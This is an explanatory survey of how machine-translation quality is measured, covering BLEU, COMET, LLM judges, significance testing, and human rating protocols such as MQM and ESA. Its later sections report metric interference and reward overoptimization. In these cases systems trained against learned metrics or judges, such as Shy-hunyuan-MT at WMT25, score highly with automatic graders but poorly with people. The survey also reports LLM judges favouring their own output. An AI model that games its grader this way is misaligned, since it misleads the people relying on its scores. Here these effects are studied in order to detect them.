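| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 75.0 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 74.3 |

COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters instead of words. COMET's lead over BLEU was largest when the two systems were close in quality, which is when a developer most needs help. In 203 of the pairs where human ratings differed significantly, BLEU favoured the system that people liked less. The median difference in those cases was 1.3 BLEU points, and researchers often report gains of that size as progress. Because COMET was trained on ratings of news translations, Kocmi and colleagues also tested the metrics on 78 pairs of systems translating parliamentary discussions. COMET picked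 the system that people preferred in 93.6 percent of those pairs, and BLEU did so in 61.5 percent.

Kocmi and colleagues advised researchers to use COMET as the main metric and chrF as a second one, and to stop using BLEU. In 2022, the organisers of WMT's metrics task also called for researchers to stop using BLEU. By then, Kocmi and colleagues had already reviewed WMT's earlier results and found no year in which BLEU correlated better with human ratings than chrF did.

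A second metric is only a limited check on the first. Mathur and colleagues compared the wrong decisions of five metrics over 1,362 pairs of systems and found that more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five. If BLEU and chrF both favour a system, they may be making the same mistake.

The Microsoft ratings also offer evidence on the older suspicion that BLEU led researchers to drop good ideas. Microsoft's developers screened new versions of their own systems with BLEU and sent only those with higher scores to human raters. In 161 significant comparisons between old and new versions, BLEU's rankings matched the raters' 99.4 percent of the time, more often than any other metric's. In 246 comparisons with other companies' systems, which nobody had screened this way, BLEU's accuracy was 90.7 percent and COMET's was 98.4 percent. The screening probably explains BLEU's higher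 accuracy on Microsoft's own systems, because a version that people would have liked but BLEU scored lower never reached the raters. Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence. Nobody rated the rejected versions, and the remaining pairs may have been easy, since almost every metric did well on them.

### Chance, power and the size of a difference

One system's lead over another on a test set may depend on which segments the organiser happened to choose. The paired bootstrap test estimates how likely that is. From a test set of 500 segments, a program draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two systems' scores on that draw. It repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If one system leads in at least 95 percent of the draws, researchers usually call its lead statistically significant.

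When Kocmi and colleagues ignored system pairs whose metric scores did not differ significantly in the bootstrap test, BLEU's accuracy rose from 74.6 to 83.4 percent and COMET's from 83.4 to 95.1 percent. However, human raters had found significant differences in 27 percent of the pairs discarded for BLEU and 17 percent of those discarded for COMET.

A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose one system is truly 2 points better than another on a 100-point scale, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across segments. A test at the usual 5 percent level would detect this difference about 17 percent of the time with 100 segments, 61 percent with 500 and 97 percent with 1,500. Kreutzer and colleagues report that about 1,500 source texts usually give a power above 80 percent, even for translation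 systems of similar quality.

With enough segments, a difference can be statistically significant but too small for readers to notice. Mathur and colleagues compared pairs of systems in the 2019 WMT data. When the BLEU difference was significant but less than 3 points, raters found no significant difference in quality in more than half of the pairs. Between 3 and 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. When the BLEU difference was not significant, raters preferred one of the systems in half the cases. A cut-off high enough to exclude false improvements would therefore also reject many real ones.

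*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), the report on WMT's 2024 metrics task, separated two meanings of a "significant" difference between systems. For each metric, it estimated how large a lead in metric score must be for an 80 percent chance that the metric's scores differ significantly, and how large it must be for an 80 percent chance that expert ratings differ significantly.

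| Lead needed for an 80 percent chance of | English to German | English to Spanish | Japanese to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| a significant difference in BLEU | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| a significant difference in expert ratings (BLEU) | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 |
| a significant difference in COMET-22 | 0.0043 | 0.0055 | 0.0046 |
| a significant difference in expert ratings (COMET-22) | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.021 |

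A lead of one BLEU point is usually enough to rule out luck in the choice of segments, but the lead may have to be several times larger before human ratings differ reliably. The lead required also varies far more between languages for BLEU than for COMET-22, a 2022 version of COMET. The 11-point figure for Spanish is only a rough guide, because when Freitag and colleagues left out one system at a time and predicted its results from the rest, the precision of the BLEU predictions ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

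*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) uses a large private collection of human ratings to find how far apart two systems' metric scores must be for the metric and people to prefer the same system in a given share of pairs. For 80 percent agreement, the difference must be 2.34 points in BLEU or 0.0056 in COMET-22. These thresholds are lower than those for expert ratings in German and Spanish because people only have to prefer the same system as the metric, even if the difference in their ratings isn't significant.

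### Agreement on systems and on single segments

When two systems are about equally good, the raters' order is close to random, so pairwise accuracy gives or denies a metric credit by luck. In 2024 WMT replaced pairwise accuracy with soft pairwise accuracy, and stopped using Pearson correlation, because researchers mostly use metrics to rank systems.

Soft pairwise accuracy uses p-values as a measure of confidence. For systems *i* and *j*, let *p* be the probability of seeing a lead for *i* at least as large as the actual one if the systems were equally good. It is close to 0 when *i* is clearly ahead, about 0.5 when the two are level, and close to 1 when *j* is clearly ahead. The program calculates this once from the human ratings and once from the metric's scores, and gives the metric

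1 − |*p*<sub>human</sub> − *p*<sub>metric</sub>|

for that pair. The final score is the average over all pairs. If the human value is 0.01 and the metric's is 0.03, the metric earns 0.98. If raters find the systems level, at 0.5, but the metric puts one clearly ahead, at 0.02, it earns 0.52, whichever system it favours.

Both kinds of pairwise accuracy compare averages over a whole test set. A metric can do well on them and still be unreliable on any one translation, because many of its errors cancel out in the average. That matters when someone uses the metric to choose the best of several translations of a sentence. WMT therefore also compares pairs of translations of the same segment, counting how often the metric and the raters agree on which is better or agree that they are tied. Most metrics almost never give two translations the same score, so WMT treats very close scores as a tie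 and picks the cut-off that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

Participants in the 2024 comparison also entered "sentinel metrics", which are trained on human ratings but deliberately given only part of the evidence. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues had introduced these metrics in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*.

| Metric | Systems, English to German | Segments, English to German | Segments, English to Spanish |
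|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET, a leading learned metric | 0.905 | 0.530 | 0.688 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.822 | 0.517 | 0.683 |
| BLEU | 0.736 | 0.431 | 0.680 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source text | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.680 |

The source-only sentinel doesn't use the translation, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score and can only predict ties. Its accuracy of 0.680 for Spanish must therefore be the share of pairs that the raters tied. Compared with the sentinel, BLEU provided no useful information about single Spanish translations and almost no useful information about German ones, and even XCOMET added less than one percentage point for Spanish.

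The translation-only sentinel agreed with raters better than BLEU did on German systems, though it could not check whether a translation kept the meaning of the source. A metric can therefore agree closely with raters without measuring accuracy, as long as the systems that write the most fluent German are also the most accurate. The sentinel would fail on a system whose translations were fluent but inaccurate.

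The ranking of metrics can also change from one year to the next, as the texts and languages change. Across all its 2024 comparisons, WMT ranked BLEU 23rd of 26 metrics, with learned metrics at the top. For 2025 the organisers chose harder texts and many new language pairs (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). LLM judges agreed best with people on the quality of whole systems. On single segments, chrF and two other reference-based metrics that had not learned from human ratings beat the trained metrics that had recently done well. The organisers called this surprising and asked for further analysis.

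### Human raters on the metrics' scale

A segment accuracy of 0.53 is hard to judge without knowing how well a second human rater would do. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, measured this on seven WMT test sets in which several people had rated the same translations. They took one set of ratings as the standard and scored the other raters against it as if they were metrics. They also made sure no rater contributed to both sides, because people agree with themselves more than with others.

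The standard always came from MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which trained raters mark every error and its severity. The table shows some of the results in percent. Where several other MQM groups took part, it shows the one that agreed best with the standard on segments.

| Test set | Evaluator | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | Other MQM raters | 96.5 | 58.9 |
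| | BLEURT-20, a learned metric | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| English to German, 2022 | Other MQM raters | 92.6 | 61.1 |
| | MetricX-23-QE, a learned metric without references | 94.9 | 57.6 |
| English to German, 2023 | Other MQM raters | 93.5 | 58.4 |
| | MetricX-23-QE | 92.1 | 62.5 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | Raters using a simpler method, ESA | 80.1 | 63.8 |
| | CometKiwi-XXL, a learned metric without references | 86.1 | 67.2 |

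MQM raters ranked first consistently only in the 2020 data. In 2023 and 2024, several metrics ranked above most of the human raters. Proietti and colleagues still think it is premature to say that metrics evaluate translations as well as people do.

One interpretation is that the metrics are as reliable as a single professional rater, which is statistically plausible because people make random errors. If each rating were the true quality plus independent random error with the same variance as the true quality, two raters would correlate at 0.5, while a perfect metric would correlate with either of them at 0.71. A metric with smaller random errors than one rater would outrank that rater, even if it were less accurate than the average of several.

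Another reading is that the metrics have learned to imitate the standard. Many are trained on earlier MQM ratings, so they may reproduce how MQM spreads its scores, or even the habits of particular raters. Proietti and colleagues describe a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had explicitly fitted it to the raters. Raters who use ESA (Error Span Annotation) mark errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100. They are at a disadvantage here because they follow different instructions from the people who set the standard.

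Some of the human results may also be poor for reasons unrelated to the metrics. In the 2023 German data, most human raters fell into the same statistical group as BLEU when ranking systems, which suggests careless or confused rating. That test set had only 145 usable segments. The segment measure may also favour metrics, because metrics give finely graded scores while people use a few round numbers.

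The Spanish test may have been too easy. The sentinel that is given only the translation matched the ESA raters at the system level and beat them at the segment level. Since it did this without the source text, the translations probably differed mostly in small matters of style, in which case the test could not show whether metrics detect serious changes of meaning. Proietti and colleagues cite other studies in which metrics missed wrong numbers, genders and word senses.

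The result shows that agreement with one set of ratings can no longer rank the best metrics reliably. A higher score may mean that a metric judges translations better, or only that it matches those particular raters more closely. Proietti and colleagues recommend using harder texts and collecting several ratings per translation, so that metrics are compared with a consensus. In 2025 WMT collected two ratings of each translation in 14 of its 16 language pairs, partly so that the organisers could rank a human rater alongside the metrics.

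### What the same checks find in language-model tests

A benchmark with an answer key can show that a model's answers are correct, but someone still has to check whether the total score matches anything outside the test, such as which model people find more useful. Kreutzer and colleagues argue that this kind of check, called meta-evaluation, is largely missing from multilingual tests of large language models. It requires model outputs, along with human judgements and automatic scores of those outputs, and developers rarely publish all three.

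One test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models and pick the better one. In each of 18 languages, four LLM judges graded 200 pairs of answers that users had already voted on. The judges' agreement with the users, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged between 0.20 and 0.28, and no judge was best in every language. It is impossible to say how much of this low agreement is due to the judges, because nobody had measured how well a second user would agree with the first, as a human baseline like the one Proietti and colleagues built would show.

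Kreutzer and colleagues then applied other practices from translation research to comparisons between small language models. Many multilingual benchmarks consist of machine-translated English questions, so the first experiment tested whether translation changes the result. They took 250 prompts that people had written in five languages, translated them into another language and back, and compared two models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on both versions. GPT-4o picked the better answer. On the original prompts, Aya's share of wins was 0.18 higher than Gemma's, averaged over the languages. Its lead was 0.20 after translation by Google Translate and 0.32 after translation by a larger Aya model. In Chinese, Gemma led by 0.21 on the original prompts, which was not significant, but Aya led by 0.20 after translation. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that Aya was trained on more machine-translated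 text and so handled its oddities better.

In the second experiment, on sample size, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answered 500 difficult prompts in each of 23 languages. Aya's average lead was 0.49, but it ranged from 0.93 in Hebrew to −0.21 in English, where Qwen won. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a significant difference, but 300 Chinese prompts were not. Most of the surveyed multilingual benchmarks that require written answers have fewer than 500 prompts per language, so many published comparisons may use too few prompts to distinguish similar models.

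The experiment also shows that a significance test cannot detect when a result depends on the models' settings. Kreutzer and colleagues had run both models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes word choice fairly random, and later found that this hurt Qwen. In Japanese, Aya led by 42.6 percentage points at 1.0, but Qwen led by 10 at 0. The winner also changed in Portuguese. Testing more prompts at 1.0 would have made the misleading result look more certain.

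An average can also hide weaker results in some languages. On a leaderboard of European languages, Mixtral-8x7B came second overall among the top five models. It was first on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but only fourth on average for languages with fewer than ten million speakers. The overall ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for Estonian or Slovenian.

Kreutzer and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist for developers. It covers whether people wrote or edited the prompts, whether the metric suits every language in the test, and whether the report includes significance tests, an estimate of power and the variation between repeated runs. It also covers whether outliers distort the averages and whether readers can see separate scores for each task and language. Some of these checks will be harder to apply to open questions, because a good answer is harder to define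 than a good translation. But the checklist also includes releasing the outputs and the score for each prompt, which would at least let other people run the missing checks later. Mathur and colleagues, and later Proietti and colleagues, were able to re-examine years of translation metrics because WMT had published that kind of data.

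## Learned metrics and systems trained to please them

In Microsoft's tests, COMET agreed with people far more often than BLEU did. Those tests covered systems built by early 2021, when few teams used COMET for anything except scoring. Many teams now also use learned metrics to select training data, choose among possible translations and reward a system during training. A metric is less trustworthy as a judge of a system it helped build, because the system may have learned to exploit the metric's mistakes.

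### How a learned metric works

A learned metric is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. One example is COMET, which Rei and colleagues at the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020. It starts with an encoder, a network that converts a passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder was already trained on text in about a hundred languages, so passages with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, even in different languages.

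COMET converts the source, the output and the reference into three embeddings, *s*, *h* and *r*. It compares *h* with each of the other two by multiplying them number by number and by taking the absolute differences |*h* − *s*| and |*h* − *r*|. A smaller network turns these results, together with *h* and *r*, into a single score *ŷ*. To train the metric, researchers take *N* translations with human ratings *y* and adjust both networks to reduce the average squared error,

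(1/*N*) Σ(*ŷ*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>)².

COMET can therefore give a high score to "rejected" where the reference has "did not approve", but BLEU cannot match the two. However, the network learns any pattern that predicts the ratings, so its scores may depend on fluency and only weakly on whether the meaning is correct.

Google's BLEURT, also from 2020, compares the output with the reference and does not use the source. MetricX, another Google metric, now starts from a large language model. According to Lavie and colleagues, its 2025 version was trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023, with a label on each example showing whether the rater had given an overall score or marked errors under MQM.

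CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, scores a translation using only the source and the output, which researchers call quality estimation. This saves the cost of a reference translation and keeps a poor one from making the score less reliable. At WMT25, BLEU's agreement with human judgments was 0.15 lower in three language pairs with weak references than in five with excellent ones. A metric that needs no reference can also score a translation of any text, so a translation system can use it while translating.

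LLM judges need no training on human ratings. GEMBA, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, is a set of prompts for grading translations with a language model. In one version, GEMBA-ESA, the model follows the ESA protocol for human raters.

### How a metric enters the system it grades

The simplest way to train a system toward a metric is to use the metric to filter the training data. Developers score millions of translated sentences and discard those with low scores, so the system learns only from translations with high scores, including any that the metric overrates. Kocmi and colleagues report that fifteen of the WMT25 entries used elaborate filtering of this sort, for example with CometKiwi or an LLM judge.

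A second route is reranking, in which the system generates several translations of a text and keeps the one with the highest score. Eleven WMT25 teams used a variant, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which treats the candidates as references for one another. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is the metric's score for translation *a* with *b* as the reference, the system picks the candidate *a* with the highest average

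(1/*N*) Σ *u*(*a*, *b*<sub>i</sub>)

over all *N* candidates *b*<sub>i</sub>. The winner is the one that most resembles the others, by the metric's measure of resemblance.

A system that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of eight candidates will on average score 2.0 points above the mean but be only 1.0 point better. If the errors were twice as large, the score would rise by 3.2 points and the quality by 0.6, so a worse metric shows a larger gain. Scoring the chosen candidate with a second metric helps only if that metric's errors differ from the first's. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second will show a gain of 1.5 points in the original example, which is still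 half a point too much.

In reinforcement learning, the metric's score serves as a reward. With a common method called GRPO, the system writes several translations of the same text, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Reranking can only choose among translations the system already produces, whereas many rounds of rewards can lead the system to write in new ways. Some of the resulting translations may be unlike any of the human-rated examples used to train the metric, and the metric's errors on them may be large.

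In 2025 Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues named this problem metric interference. Their *Adding Chocolate to Mint* found that data filtering and metric-guided decoding both strongly distort the scores of individual translations. The distortion also affected related metrics that had played no part in building the system. In 2024 Kovacs and colleagues had compared neural metrics with human ratings and found that the metrics overrated translations chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding, even when the decoding used a different neural metric. A likely reason is that the metrics share errors, since many of them start from the same encoder and learn from the same WMT ratings.

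### The automatic winner at WMT25

The WMT25 organisers published an automatic ranking before the human ratings were ready. It averaged scores from five graders: the learned metrics XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using the GEMBA-ESA prompt. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that some teams had optimised their systems for these metrics, and said that human ratings would replace the ranking.

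Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small system with 7 billion parameters, came first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it by GRPO with two rewards: XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric used in the ranking, and a GEMBA prompt with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. Human raters then placed it as follows. A range such as 8–12 means that the ratings could not reliably separate it from its neighbours, and the human reference counts as one of the entries.

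| From English into | Human ranking of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its score (0–100) | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

In Korean, it shared the top places with the human translation and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human raters ranked Gemini highest overall, and it was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. The separate grades for the two systems show where the automatic ranking was wrong.

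| Grader | Czech: Shy | Czech: Gemini | Arabic: Shy | Arabic: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 (nearer 0 is better) | −5.5 | −6.2 | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Human raters | 87.1 | 88.7 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

In both languages, all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both LLM judges and the human raters scored Gemini higher. Averaging the five automatic scores didn't help much, because three of them favored Shy-hunyuan-MT.

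The organisers say that the metric-based rewards "may" explain the gap between the automatic and human rankings, and point to similar drops for other systems, some of which also used metrics in training or reranking. The evidence supports this explanation, but the size of the effect is unknown because people didn't rate a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without those rewards. The Arabic result probably has another cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task asked for the Egyptian variety, and raters gave those translations scores near zero. For Maasai, the automatic ranking used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking too and sixth in the human one, although no translation into Maasai scored as high as 10 out of 100.

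Lavie and colleagues tested the explanation more broadly. They measured how well metrics agreed with people on all WMT25 systems, then on a selection of systems unlikely to have used metrics in training, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, averaged over 14 language pairs.

| Evaluator | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
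| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |

The learned metrics improved and the others barely changed, as interference would predict. The sentinel improved most. It doesn't use the source text, so the metric-tuned systems had probably learned to write in a way that trained metrics reward regardless of what the source means. Interference doesn't explain everything, though, because even on the selected systems COMET-22 only matched BLEU.

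### Learned metrics and LLM judges in 2026

More recent comparisons also favour LLM judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six learned metrics from 2022 to 2024 and several LLM judges reproduced the human ranking of eight WMT25 translations of the same paragraph. It used about 200 English paragraphs translated into Chinese and about 200 translated into Russian. Agreement was measured by Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of translations ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so guessing gives about 0.

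The best learned metric scored 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations two at a time, scored 0.22 and 0.31. It chose the translation that people liked best in 20 percent of the Chinese cases and 36 percent of the Russian ones, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice. Even Gemini's figures are low, partly because the human raters often disagreed with each other. On a set of translations that every WMT25 rater scored, the correlation between two raters averaged 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, so no evaluator could have matched their ratings closely.

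LLM judges are also biased by the order in which answers appear in the prompt. Swapping the two Chinese translations changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdict in 51 percent of comparisons and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash's in 14 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore asked for every verdict twice, once in each order.

A good judge also needs a good prompt. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. They then measured how well other evaluators found the same errors, and how often each ranked two translations of the same text in the same order as the linguists.

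| Evaluator | Finding errors (F1, percent) | Ordering pairs (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| ORBIT-MC, three LLM judges combined | 52.1 | 69.3 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric | 24.3 | 58.3 |

An evaluator gets a high F1 only if it finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. GEMBA-ESA, running on a 2026 model, ordered translations no better than the learned metric did. ORBIT-MC, which Popov and colleagues designed, found errors at least as well as an expert at about a twentieth of the cost, but was still behind on ordering. The team had compared prompts on the same 600 translations, which may make the result look better than it is, although they also tried a simpler version of their judge on five other language pairs.

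Small, open models can also serve as judges. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agree with human judgments of whole systems better than traditional neural metrics do. The WMT26 organisers seem to have reached a similar view of small models, since Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists their findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

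As LLM judges have improved, developers have started using them to build translation systems. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to pick their WMT26 entry from its own translations and those of GPT-5.4. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Cohere that used an LLM judge at nearly every stage. The judge selected difficult texts, rejected synthetic translations that scored below 70, and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning barely changed the average score, which went from 80.1 to 80.0, but translation quality fell in some less common languages. The team attributes this to the judge's weakness in those languages. A further round of training reversed the decline.

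Cohere measured this progress with GEMBA-ESA, the same kind of judge. North Small Translate scored 83.6 on the WMT26 texts, compared with 76.5 for Command A+, a general model on the same foundation. On an older test set scored with xCOMET, North Small Translate was slightly behind Command A+, by 80.6 to 81.0. Google Translate scored 68.2 with GEMBA-ESA and 80.8 with xCOMET. The GEMBA-ESA ranking may well be right, given the record of learned metrics, but North Small Translate had learned to score well with that judge, so only human ratings can settle which ranking is right.

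### Graders and leaderboards for frontier models

Developers of general-purpose models also train against graders and then report scores from similar graders. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the effects of heavy training of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for many human ratings, they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against an imitation, its score from the imitation kept rising, while its score from the original rose and then fell. The fall came later when the imitation was larger or had more training data. In this experiment, training on an imperfect grader helped up to a point, but that grader's scores did not show when further training had started to do harm.

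An LLM judge may also prefer text like its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models can often recognise their own summaries, and that the better a model had learned to do so, the more it favoured them. The WMT25 grades show why this bias is hard to isolate. GPT-4.1 ranked its own Czech translations second, while people placed them seventh to ninth. But Command A, a model from another company, ranked GPT-4.1's translations first. The two judges may share a preference that people don't have, in which case adding Command A as a second judge would not expose the problem.

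One sign of such a preference appears in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), which used GPT-4.1 mini to rank the WMT26 systems. For Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the entries included one translation that a person wrote from scratch and one that a person made by correcting machine output. In both pairs, the judge ranked the corrected machine output first and the translation from scratch fifteenth. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may favor translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as machine output tends to. The study had no human ratings to distinguish between these explanations.

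Human ratings can also be inflated if developers can choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's rating. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had ratings with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high, for the same reason that reranking inflates a metric. New votes after publication would gradually correct this error.

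They would not correct a second advantage, which is access to Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. In their experiments, training on Arena data raised a model's results on Arena-style questions by up to 112 percent in relative terms. A model can improve that much at pleasing Arena voters without improving as much at other work. The Arena's operators defended private testing as a way for developers to find the version people like best. That is a fair reason to run the tests, but it doesn't justify hiding the results.

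WMT's rules limit this kind of selection. Each team must name one primary entry before human rating begins, so no team can submit ten systems to the raters and report the best.

### Keeping some of the evidence independent

Training on a metric can still produce better translations. Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences, and human evaluation confirmed the gains. Algharb, a WMT25 system that used quality estimation and minimum Bayes risk decoding, came first with human raters for English to Chinese, ahead of every commercial model. Even Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues also found that people preferred translations chosen by several metrics to those chosen by one, presumably because a translation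 is less likely to benefit from errors in all of them.

The harm comes from using the same scores as proof of success. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to compare versions of a system with any metric used in training it. Pombal and colleagues' results extend this advice to closely related metrics, which are also compromised. BLEU was a useful check in 2025 because hardly anyone was still optimising for it.

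Human ratings are the other safeguard, provided that the metric doesn't determine what the raters see. At WMT25 the automatic ranking also determined which systems went to the raters, about 18 per language pair, and the rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every system except obvious failures. When North Small Translate was being developed, early human evaluation showed that it had trouble with tone, formality and idioms, and the team created new training data for each.

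## How people rate translations and why they disagree

Researchers use human ratings to train and check metrics, so any fault in the ratings also affects the metrics. Raters differ in skill, strictness and attention. What they notice also depends on the protocol, the instructions that set what they see and how they answer. WMT has replaced its protocol several times since 2006, usually to fix a fault in the previous one.

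### From five-point scales to Direct Assessment

In 2006 the researchers who entered systems at WMT also served as raters and scored translations for adequacy and fluency on five-point scales. One rater's 3 could be another's 4, which made their scores hard to compare. From 2008 to 2016 WMT used relative ranking instead. Raters ordered several translations of the same sentence from best to worst, so a strict rater and a lenient one could still agree.

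A ranking doesn't show how far apart two translations are, or whether the best one is any good. If there are too many systems to show a rater at once, a system that mostly appears beside strong rivals also gets a worse average rank than it deserves. Organisers can correct for this with a statistical model that estimates each system's strength from all the comparisons, but the estimate is harder to interpret than an average score.

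In 2017 WMT adopted Direct Assessment, in which a rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100 for adequacy. Earlier studies had found that raters were more consistent on a 100-point scale than on a five-point one, and that fluency ratings closely followed adequacy ratings. To correct for strictness, the organisers convert each score *x* into

*z* = (*x* − *x̄*)/*s*,

where *x̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of that rater's own scores. If a strict rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and a lenient one averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, then a 70 from the first and an 85 from the second both become 1. The correction can mislead if one rater happens to get worse translations than another, because that rater will only look strict. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, list both kinds of score for WMT's 2020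 Chinese-to-English task. DeepMind's system came first on the original scores and sixth on the converted ones.

WMT had crowd workers rate translations into English by comparing them with a reference translation, so the workers did not need to know the source language. The organisers discarded ratings from people who failed quality checks. But nobody can tell from a score of 70 alone whether the rater missed a serious error or saw it and forgave it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers tested older, weaker systems, and that the 2018 claim of human parity also relied on crowd workers.

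### How marked errors become a score

In MQM, which came out of European Union research projects between 2012 and 2018, trained raters have to show their reasons by highlighting each error and giving it a category and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact.

Suppose a system has to translate "Der Ausschuss hat den neuen Haushalt am Freitag nicht gebilligt. Die Abstimmung wird im März wiederholt." The German means that the committee did not approve the new budget on Friday and that the vote will be repeated in March. The system writes "The committee approved the new budget on Friday. The vote becomes repeated in March", without a final full stop. A rater using Freitag and colleagues' version of MQM might mark the translation as follows.

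| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "approved" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "becomes repeated" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

Lower scores are better. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so the worst possible score is 25. A completely garbled segment also receives 25. The segment's score is the average of all raters' totals. If a second rater overlooks the missing "not" and marks only the other two errors, that rater's total is 1.1 and the average is 3.6.

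Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and gave a stable ranking. They estimate that closely reproducing their full ranking takes 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Professional translators must supply these ratings, which makes MQM expensive.

ESA is cheaper because raters don't categorize errors. They still mark each error as major or minor, then choose a score from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe 33 as "flawed" and 66 as "good", with small issues. The first rater might give the budget translation 30, and the one who missed the negation might give it 75, for an average of 52.5. Marking errors is meant to make raters think about them before scoring, but no formula links the marks to the score, so two raters who mark identical errors can still choose different scores.

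For 2026, WMT used contrastive ESA, which shows raters three translations of a document at once. Like relative ranking, it lets them compare translations, and spotting an error in one can alert them to the same error in another. But each translation still gets its own score, now in steps of 5 points with fuller descriptions of the scores. For example, a score of 45 to 60 means the translation conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision.

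Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the protocol on ten English-to-Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a person. Showing raters three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points, although raters became slightly less consistent with themselves. A translation scored about half a point lower when a stronger one was on the same screen, which matters little if the program mixes the systems at random.

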